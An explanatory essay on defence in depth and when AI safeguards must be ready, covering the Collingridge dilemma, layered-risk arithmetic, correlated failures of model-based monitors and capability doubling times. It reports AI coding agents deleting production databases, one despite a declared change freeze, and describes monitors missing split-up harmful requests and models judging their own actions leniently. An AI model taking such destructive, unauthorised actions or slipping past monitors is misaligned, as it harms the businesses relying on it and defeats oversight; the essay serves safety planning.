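# Defence in depth and the timing of AI controls: having a response ready before a capability is hard to reverse

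## Why control is easiest before the need for it is known

Defence in depth means layering several different safeguards so that harm follows only if all of them fail. In artificial intelligence, the timing of the safeguards matters as well as their number. Some steps are hard to reverse, either because nobody can undo them or because undoing them is so expensive or slow that most of the harm remains. A safeguard that starts working after such a step may have little left to protect. Developers, their customers and governments therefore have to decide which safeguards must be working when a new capability arrives, often before anyone can show that the capability is dangerous.

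### Two incidents, and the day before each

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released the WizardLM-2 language models and posted the weights of two of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. The team took the weights down within hours. It said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for offensive output required for every new model, and promised to run the test and release the models again. By then several people had downloaded the model and posted it elsewhere, which the team's licence permitted, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In July 2026 one of the copies, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still showed 9,808 downloads for the preceding month.

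The day before the release, the team could still have run the test. It could also have opened its planned online demonstration and kept the files private for another week. Once the files had been out for a day, it could only delete its own page. Offensive text is a fairly mild danger, but the release would have been just as irreversible if the model had posed a serious one.

The other incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, meaning that the model could carry out actions through software as well as produce text. By Crane's account, summarised in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test copy of the system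 when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It then used an access token, a kind of software key, to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and some rental firms afterwards could find no record of the people arriving to collect their cars.

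The token carried production privileges, which are permissions to change the systems and data that an organisation or its customers rely on, rather than test copies. According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, the token opened the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway's dashboard held every deletion for 48 hours so that the owner could cancel it, but the same command sent through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once. A narrower token would have kept the agent away from the live data, and a delay on the API would have let Crane undo the command. Railway added the delay within days.

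PocketOS was lucky to get its data back. Techzine and other early reports described months of data as beyond full recovery, but Railway later restored the database, as Tom's Hardware confirmed. The restoration could not undo the outage, which lasted 30 hours according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary.

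The test Microsoft's team skipped and the delay Railway's API lacked are control points. A control point is a place in a system, a supply chain or a decision process where someone can still prevent, limit, halt or undo what an AI system does. A response mechanism is a tested arrangement of people, authority and tools for responding to a danger once someone has detected it. A backup becomes part of a response mechanism only when somebody knows how to restore it and has tried doing so.

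An instruction to the model is weaker than either. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a declared freeze on all changes. The freeze was a rule, and the agent could still access the database. Crane came to the same view after his own loss. He wrote in a post, quoted in The Indian Express article *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, that system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

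### The dilemma of control

The best-known account of why safeguards arrive late is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He described a dilemma of control, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young and still easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge attributed the later difficulty to entrenchment, his word for the way a mature technology becomes fixed in place as the economy and society adjust to it.

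Railway's API is a small example of both. Immediate deletion made sense when commands came from deployment scripts, written by engineers who knew what they were deleting. The risk grew as agents began to use the same interface, and by then customers' scripts relied on its behaviour. But the case fits Collingridge imperfectly, because the weakness was already on record. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the company's documentation already stated. The old behaviour also cannot have been very deeply entrenched, since Railway fixed the weakness within days once the story had spread. Part of the delay was ordinary inattention.

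One might expect Collingridge to have called for better forecasting. He thought that nobody could predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and he regarded error as an unavoidable part of being human, a view he took from the philosopher Karl Popper. He asked instead what sort of decision leaves people able to recover when it turns out to be wrong. His answers, as Genus and Stirling set them out, overlap a good deal:

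- The decision should be corrigible, so that people can find a specific error and put it right.
- It should be controllable, so that society can redirect the whole technology effectively, in time and at a bearable price. Collingridge measured this by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.
- It should be flexible, with other options kept open so that nobody relies on one technology alone.
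- It should be insensitive to error, which means that people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly.

When nobody knew in advance what control would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. He also drew up a list of warning signs of inflexibility from cases such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

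The two incidents differ more clearly in how hard they are to reverse than in how much harm they do. With a 48-hour delay in place, someone can reverse a mistaken deletion with a click, but no amount of money would collect all the copies of published weights.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, uses the record of environmental and safety regulation to argue that societies can sometimes manage technological risks in time, which the dilemma, taken literally, would rule out. It restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control and looks for cases where that tension eased. In some of them, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. Chemists already know how pollutants behave, for example, even when they come from a new kind of factory. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a small number of competent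 organisations run the risky equipment, and engineers can build several layers of safety into it.

It is doubtful how far this reassurance extends to AI. The article counts diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases, and general-purpose models seem to be an example. A hosted model, which users reach through the developer's or a provider's servers, at least resembles a power station in that an identifiable operator can monitor its use and cut off access. Open-weight models have no such operator because anyone can download, run and modify them. In one of the article's more encouraging examples, regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts this pattern of lagging and catching up as a success only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

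### The pacing problem, and an objection

This problem is called the dilemma of control, or Collingridge dilemma. Writers on technology law also discuss the "pacing problem", the tendency of innovation to outrun the laws meant to govern it. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Proposals to deal with the problem are called anticipatory governance or upstream governance. In AI policy, the same concern motivates work on emergency preparedness and if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if its models reach a stated ability. These terms differ in scope. The pacing problem is mainly about legislatures and regulators, whereas Railway needed no new law to delay a deletion.

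Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, argued in a 2018 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, that the Collingridge dilemma restates the pacing problem. In his view, it puts more stress on social causes and implies that new technologies should be restricted while they are young and manageable. He thinks this approach leads to the precautionary principle, under which developers may not proceed until they have proved that their inventions will do no harm. He also complains that people who call for upstream governance rarely say what it would consist of. He expects societies to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before.

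The complaint about vagueness is fair, and the only good reply is to name particular controls and the dates by which they have to work. The objection is weaker as a reading of Collingridge, who wanted trial and error in small steps, which is close to muddling through. According to Genus and Stirling, he added that people should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally, and for those decisions his advice is restrictive. But muddling through depends on people surviving their mistakes in good enough condition to learn from them. The disagreement is therefore about how many steps in AI leave no room for correction.

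Genus and Stirling point out that small steps are poorly suited to problems that need fast and large changes, such as climate change. They also point out that Collingridge never settled who counts as affected by a technology or how those people would get a say in decisions about it. This omission is a practical problem for AI controls, because a stop button is of little use until somebody has the authority to press it.

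### Copies, damage and dependence

People lose the ability to take a step back for three different reasons, and each calls for a different preparation.

Once a model's weights are public, copies may exist that nobody can recall, as with WizardLM-2. The same happened with *Mage-Flow*, another Microsoft model. After Microsoft's own page disappeared from Hugging Face, a user re-hosted the weights there, describing the upload as an unmodified archive copy under the original licence. A developer can still withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and to a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both for every customer. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, a newsletter account, the order came at 5:21 pm and the models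 were unreachable by 9:59 pm. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and pointed to the disruption for customers, but the withdrawal worked, although it could not reach anything that users had already produced with the models.

Sometimes the owner still controls the system, but the data, money or time is already lost. Recovery then depends largely on whether a copy survives. In October 2026, an AI agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before its release. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to cut the season again from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, disputes the cause and blames "the human factor". Whatever the cause, a working backup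 would have turned months of lost work into a short delay, much as Railway's recovery did for PocketOS.

Finally, people may depend on the system. An operator can still switch it off, but doing so causes harm, so the operator will hesitate. Dependence builds up gradually, and an operator can reduce it by giving enough notice. When GitHub (2026) decided to close GitHub Models, a service that gave developers access to AI models, it announced the final date about a month ahead and scheduled two short interruptions to help customers prepare. Fable 5's customers had a few hours' notice, but it had launched only three days earlier, so most of them are unlikely to have built much on it. A sudden withdrawal after three years would do more harm.

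### The principle

If an AI capability could cause harm that is hard to reverse, working safeguards to prevent, limit, stop or undo that harm must be in place before the capability becomes available. There should be several, so that they back one another up. A capability becomes available when a model's open weights are published or, for an agent, when someone grants it production privileges.

Preparing a response before an irreversible step takes less foresight than the dilemma of control might suggest. People can usually tell whether a step can be reversed well before they can tell what harm it will do. Microsoft's team, for example, did not need to know whether WizardLM-2 was toxic to know that publishing it was irreversible. A team still needs some foresight to choose which safeguards to prepare, because a test for offensive language will not reveal that a model is good at breaking into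 computers.

AI development can continue under this principle. A developer whose safeguards work can go ahead, and many steps are so easy to undo that trial and error is the better method. The principle can still delay some steps, because a developer whose safeguards are not ready has to postpone the step or take it in a form that can be withdrawn, such as offering a hosted model first and deciding later whether to release the weights.

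A control can be built too early, because it then rests on guesses about how people will use the technology, and those guesses may be wrong. If, years ago, Railway had required a person to confirm every deletion sent through its API, the check would have obstructed the automated scripts the API was meant to serve, and engineers would probably have found a way around it before the first agent arrived. The control has to work by the time the capability does, so how late its builders can safely start depends on how long it takes to build.

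## How layers of defence combine, and what a missing response layer costs

Defence in depth was first a military term for successive defensive lines, arranged so that an attacker who broke through the first still faced the rest. Nuclear engineers turned the idea into a written method. In 1996 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels of defence for a nuclear power station, ranging from preventing small deviations, through preventing core damage, to limiting the consequences of an accident. Agencies still disagree about the number of levels, and their schemes have between two and five.

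Having more layers does not guarantee more protection. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident on 23 January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, so only a single low-voltage switch prevented detonation. Multiplying the four mechanisms' small failure rates before the flight would have given a very low probability of detonation, but that calculation assumes the mechanisms fail independently, and one accident disabled three of them.

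Nuclear engineers therefore want layers to be independent, so that one event cannot disable several, and diverse in design, so that they do not all share a hidden flaw. Spare equipment alone is not enough. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the tsunami knocked out the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries together. Waterproofing some of the generators and batteries, or moving them to higher ground, would have helped more than adding another generator in the same place.

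The US Department of Defense was using the term "defence in depth" for computer security by 2002. Security specialists never settled on one set of layers. Some list the barriers an intruder must cross in turn, from the edge of the network to the data, while others sort controls into physical, technical and administrative ones. Ee and colleagues think this variety suits a field with fast-changing systems and attackers who look for weak points, and they regard AI as closer to computer security than to nuclear power. Reactors come in a few well-studied designs, and engineers can usually make one safe by shutting it down. AI systems and the ways they fail are much more varied.

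For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, they propose three ways of arranging the layers:

- **By function.** The organisation lists the work it must always do, such as governing risk, controlling access and monitoring, and checks whether that work achieves its purpose. This gives some protection against threats nobody has met before, but it makes priorities hard to set.
- **By lifecycle.** The developer assigns safety work to each stage of a model's development and use, and tries to deal with problems early. Work that belongs to no single stage can get lost.
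- **By threat.** Defenders compile the methods that attackers use and prepare an answer to each, covering attacks on a model as well as attacks that use one. Accidents fall outside this arrangement altogether. It would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker.

They recommend using all three, beginning with functions, because the US standards institute NIST had already published a detailed functional framework. When they compared the functional and lifecycle lists with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, they found room for improvement in reviews before deployment and, once a model is in use, in monitoring and incident response.

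### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a simple model of the effect of such a gap. They wrote it for threats to humanity's survival, including asteroids, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, but the reasoning also works for smaller harms. They distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and it includes measures that people prepare beforehand to limit the damage. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

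The three researchers acknowledge that the boundaries between the layers are loose. At the scale of a single company, the toxicity test that Microsoft's team skipped counts as prevention, Railway's 48-hour delay as response, and a tested backup as resilience.

A threat has to get past all three layers to do its worst, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Because g and e are each conditional on the step before, the formula holds even when the layers influence one another, although people who use it often assume independence when they fill in the numbers.

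If c is 40%, g is 50% and e is 10%, then p is 2%, and halving any one of the three reduces p to 1%. Subtracting ten percentage points has a different effect on p depending on the factor. It reduces p to 1.5% if taken from c, to 1.6% if taken from g, and to zero if taken from e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should compare how many times the same amount of money could halve each factor.

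This usually leads to spreading the budget across layers. The first improvements to a neglected layer tend to be cheap and later ones cost more, so eventually the next halving is cheaper in another layer. But a planner with little money may run out before that point and do best by concentrating on one layer. Sometimes a layer is also nearly hopeless to improve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global whatever anyone does next, so g is close to 1 and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. The model leaves out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow both its spread and research on a treatment.

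The asteroid case could mislead someone planning for AI. A response factor may be close to 1 because no response could work, or because nobody has built one yet. In the second case, halving it for the first time may take very little effort, as Railway's quick fix suggests.

### How much damage comes before anyone can act

How much a response helps depends on how the harm grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider how much damage is done before people can first react, and how much it can increase in a single step after that.

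A *large* risk is already enormous at the first opportunity to react, as with the asteroid. An ordinary response comes too late, so protection has to come from prevention, resilience and measures taken in advance. A *leverage* risk starts small and then grows by a huge factor in very few steps, usually through a system that people built to concentrate power or control. Their main example is nuclear war, which a few individuals linked to a chain of command can start. They put an AI system that suddenly learns to improve itself in the same class, if a single discrete advance triggers the self-improvement. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step prevents most of the damage, so defenders should identify those steps beforehand and prepare a response for each.

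A *cascading* risk grows through many moderate steps, like an epidemic. It offers the most opportunities to respond, but responding takes more resources with every step missed. If the damage doubles every hour, a team that stops it after three hours faces eight times the original damage, or 64 times if it takes six hours.

The deletion at PocketOS resembled a large risk on a small scale, because it took nine seconds and was over before anyone could react. A key that gives access to a whole account is a leverage point, and an owner can find it beforehand by listing what each key gives access to. Published weights spread more like a cascade, because each copy can be copied again, although with WizardLM-2 this took only hours.

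For cascading risks, the three researchers advise defenders to detect damage early, while it is still easy to contain, and to respond soon after detecting it. A fast response requires maintaining the capacity to respond and having plans that can be carried out quickly. The plans must also remain usable during the emergency. The researchers' example of one that would not is a power-cut plan stored only on a computer. An AI equivalent would be a procedure for stopping an agent that depends on an account the agent can lock.

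Some harms are harder to respond to than their size suggests, because they may not look dangerous at first or may undermine the trust people need to act together. Others develop faster than defenders can respond, though technical progress can speed up the response as well as the threat.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, one each for prevention, response and resilience. Each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, so all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If the response layer does not exist yet, the other two fail together in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases, ten times as often.

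The difference adds up when a system faces the same danger repeatedly. Over a hundred separate dangerous events, the developer with all three layers has about a 10% chance of suffering the harm at least once, compared with about 63% without the response layer. How long the exposure lasts depends on the lead time of the missing control.

Suppose all three layers exist, but a common cause, such as a power failure, disables them together 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases they fail independently, as before. The chance that all three fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the common cause.

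| Arrangement | Chance that harm gets through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| No response layer | 1% |
| Three layers with a 2% common cause | about 2.1% |
| No response layer, and a 2% common cause | about 3.0% |
| Four layers, all exposed to the 2% common cause | about 2.0% |
| Three layers, with the common cause reduced to 1% | about 1.1% |

In this example, a rare common cause does more harm than leaving out one layer entirely. Adding a fourth layer exposed to the same cause barely helps, while halving the probability of that cause nearly halves the risk. The percentages are illustrative, and a developer with weaker layers or a rarer common cause would get a different ranking.

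The formula p = c × g × e still holds, but its factors change. Prevention now fails 11.8% of the time, counting the common cause. When prevention fails, response also fails about 25% of the time, because the common cause may be the reason for the first failure. When both have failed, resilience fails about 70% of the time. A team that tested resilience by itself would record a failure rate of 11.8% and badly underestimate how often it fails once the other two layers have failed.

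Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two extremes of combining safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the risk stays at 10% and nine of the techniques add no protection.

### Why AI safeguards fail together

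AI developers often use one language model to check another. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested how well such checks combine, using 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Several language models judged each action, and a fixed set of rules looked for patterns in its text. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, because the second judge let through about half of what the first had missed. The rules alone missed 13.4%, slightly more than a judge did, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to what independence predicts.

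Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the combined defence. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught none of the dangerous actions that a group of three judges had let through. If the safeguards had been tested only one at a time, the extra rules would have looked worthwhile.

His preprint has limits that matter for anyone copying the design. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set from areas they were not written to cover. Yang also could not tell how much of the judges' overlap came from similarities between the models and how much from cases that were hard for all of them.

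Knight and Leveson tested whether ordinary programs written separately to the same specification would fail independently, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial common failures (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). Buying models from different suppliers may therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that errors become more similar as capabilities rise. If this trend continues,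 individual AI checkers will improve, but combining them will add less protection.

The weakest arrangement uses the same model as worker and checker. In experiments reported in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judged actions more leniently when those actions appeared as their own earlier turns in a conversation. Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, avoided a similar weakness in the ATLAS detector. One system runs the equipment from day to day, and a separate safety system can override it and put the equipment into a safe state (Sakharov, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, 2026).

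Layers can also share an assumption. On 19 September 2008 an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was well above that in the worst accident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible, and engineers had to revise both the scenario and the protection. AI safeguards may have the same problem if a developer derives all of them from one list of expected misuses.

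Shared credentials are a more ordinary cause. At PocketOS, a single token defeated the separation between the test copy and the live system, and the deletion also removed backups, according to the OECD. A company with a monitor, an approval step and a backup effectively has one layer if a single administrator key can disable all three. Shared infrastructure creates the same problem, because a monitor and stop button that run on the cloud account the agent is damaging may disappear when the company needs them. Separate accounts cost little by comparison, and staff can test the separation by trying to restore a backup while the main account is unavailable.

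Training methods can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models behave safely against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability and models that pretend to share human goals. Three techniques that are easy to add to current models, including training on human ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They recommend prioritising techniques with unusual weaknesses, even over somewhat more reliable ones that fail in the same ways as others. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, which would give researchers a response ready if conditions change.

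### What layering can do for AI

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, favour defence in depth, with reservations. They expect flawed safeguards to protect much better together than alone, and compare them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use. Some useful layers lie outside the model, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), places society's ability to resist, recover and adapt as the last layer, much as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do with resilience.

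Bengio and colleagues see layering mainly as a defence against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. They expect it to do less about systemic risks, which they say include effects on the labour market and human autonomy. That seems right, because a gradual change in employment involves no single incident that a response team could detect and stop.

Attackers also exploit weaknesses that the layers share. For example, they can break a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. The model's refusals, the input filter and the output filter may all depend on recognising harm in a single exchange, so all three can miss the attack. According to developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, hidden malicious instructions succeeded less often over time, but their success rate within ten attempts remained relatively high.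 Those figures predate the current models.

Human reviewers add a different kind of judgement, but they tend to trust automated systems too much, and many decisions happen too fast for them to review. Confining an agent to a sandbox, an environment from which it cannot affect the outside world, avoids both problems but also prevents the agent from doing work that requires access to real systems.

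Nobody can yet reliably estimate the values in p = c × g × e for a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. They also note that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The formula is still useful for finding a layer that provides no protection. For example, a company can run a drill in which staff have to stop an agent and restore what it deleted. If nobody can do it, the response factor is 1, even if the company has a written plan.

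## How early a control has to be started

If a company finds in a drill that nobody can stop its agent, it has to build the missing control while AI models keep improving. The control has to be ready before the dangerous capability arrives. Once something goes wrong, it also has to work before the effects become permanent, which took nine seconds at PocketOS. A stop procedure that was ready a year early is still useless if staff need an hour to carry it out and the damage takes a minute. Preparation still comes first, because staff can't use a control that hasn't been built.

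### The starting level

Suppose a measurable capability doubles every d months and becomes dangerous at level C\*. If a control takes L months to build, work has to begin at least L months before the capability reaches C\*. At the latest possible start, the capability is L/d doublings below C\*, at C\* × 2^(−L/d).

Developers do not see the capability directly, only their latest test results. Say they test every E months and need R months to analyse the results and agree on what they mean. In the worst case, the capability passes the starting level the day after a test. The developer then waits E months for the next test and R months for its results, and only then starts building. The three delays add up:

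starting level = C\* × 2^(−(L + E + R)/d)

A control that takes nine months to build, with a test every two months and one month to read the results, has a total delay of 12 months. If capability doubles every seven months, work must begin when capability reaches about 30% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, work must begin at 12.5%, when most managers would still think the model harmless and a request for money would be hard to defend.

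| Total delay (L + E + R) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% of C\* | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The bottom row may be the realistic one for some controls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that most of the relevant safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and that securing a model against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. It also projected from the trend at the time that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. Agents seem to have reached that point slightly sooner. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported in November 2026 that recent models could finish tasks that take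 a person about a working week. A two-year security programme begun when the 2025 paper appeared would still have been unfinished then.

Overestimating d is worse than underestimating it. A developer who plans on seven months starts the twelve-month job at 30% of C\*. If the true figure is four months, the capability arrives in just under seven months and the control is about five months late. A developer who plans on four months when the true figure is seven finishes the control nine months before it is needed, which wastes money but hurts nobody.

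The testing delays are often easier to shorten than the building time. If the capability doubles every four months, each month saved lets the developer wait until the capability is about a fifth higher before starting work on the control.

### Measured doubling times

The most widely used figures for d come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. They introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long experts take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They found that models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

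Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a revised version with more tasks, in which horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A larger revision followed on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal gives the doubling time after that update as roughly 3.6 months. The starting level for the twelve-month job is therefore about 6% to 30% of C\*, depending on which published figure is used. The recent rates are the safer choice until measurements show a slowdown, because a late control does much more harm than an idle one.

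The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. When d is four, an error of that size could put the starting level for the twelve-month job anywhere from about 10% to 15% of C\*, a range a planner can tolerate. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

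The horizons of individual models are much less certain, especially for the strongest ones. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the strongest models could not do. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". At a doubling time of four months, the distance between 5 and 66 hours is about 15 months of progress, more than the delay in the example. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November revision added longer tasks, but its authors did not claim to have solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty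 and colleagues (2026) mention the difficulty in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Anyone who relies on METR for early warning may get it late or not at all, because METR may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model altogether. Developers also use models that nobody outside the company has seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

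Those three models appear in a METR report of 5 November, which suggests that d can shrink while a control is being built. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of its own AI. If progress speeds up that much on the day a twelve-month job begins, the progress expected over those twelve months will take only about six. Few people had planned for a speed-up this large. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

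Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The dispute still matters because, as Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes, Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal, and to monitor its internal AI work more closely, before AI let it make two years' progress in one year. In August the company believed it had not reached that point, but by November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it probably had. The investigation also took time, and a capability that doubles every four months grows by about half in 11 weeks.

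### What a single number leaves out

The formula simplifies considerably by treating capability as one quantity that doubles at a steady rate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI has no scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree is the same amount of temperature. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

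The planning rule is still usable despite this, because it depends on how many months separate a model at the starting level from one at C\*, not on how much better the second model is. Relabelling the scale doesn't change the number of months. But Fithian's result means that a planner should use a value of d that fits the stretch of the scale ahead. A doubling time measured while models were passing through the easy stretch would be too short for the harder one.

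A more serious difficulty is that abilities arrive at different times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's update had an even starker contrast. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

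In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes such figures as evidence that the usual charts mislead. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that agents there manage far shorter tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Hong (2026) reports similar evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. She tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them top its capability index.

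If Naam is right, developers have longer to prepare for dangers that depend on messy work and good judgement, such as an AI system running a research programme by itself. This extra time is less likely for computer break-ins, because an intruder can tell at once whether an attack has worked, and models have improved fastest at tasks with results that can be checked in this way. A developer therefore needs separate estimates of C\* and d for each danger, and should not assume that a model is bad at hacking because it is bad at office work.

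### Margins for what the tests miss

A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do. Testers have limited time and may not find the prompts, tools or settings that bring out the model's full ability, which is known as incomplete elicitation. Thousands of users will keep looking after testing ends. If the true capability may be m times the measured one, the developer should divide the starting level by m. In the example with a four-month doubling time, allowing for a factor of two lowers the starting level from 12.5% to about 6% and makes the start four months earlier. In general, for a doubling time of d months, the margin makes the start d × log₂(m) months earlier.

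Choosing m takes judgement, but the measurements give some idea of its size. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that is a shift of nearly five months. The error cancels out if the developer also expresses C\* in METR's units and measures it with the same tasks, but not if C\* comes from elsewhere, such as a security expert's opinion that an agent becomes dangerous once it can do a month of a skilled intruder's work.

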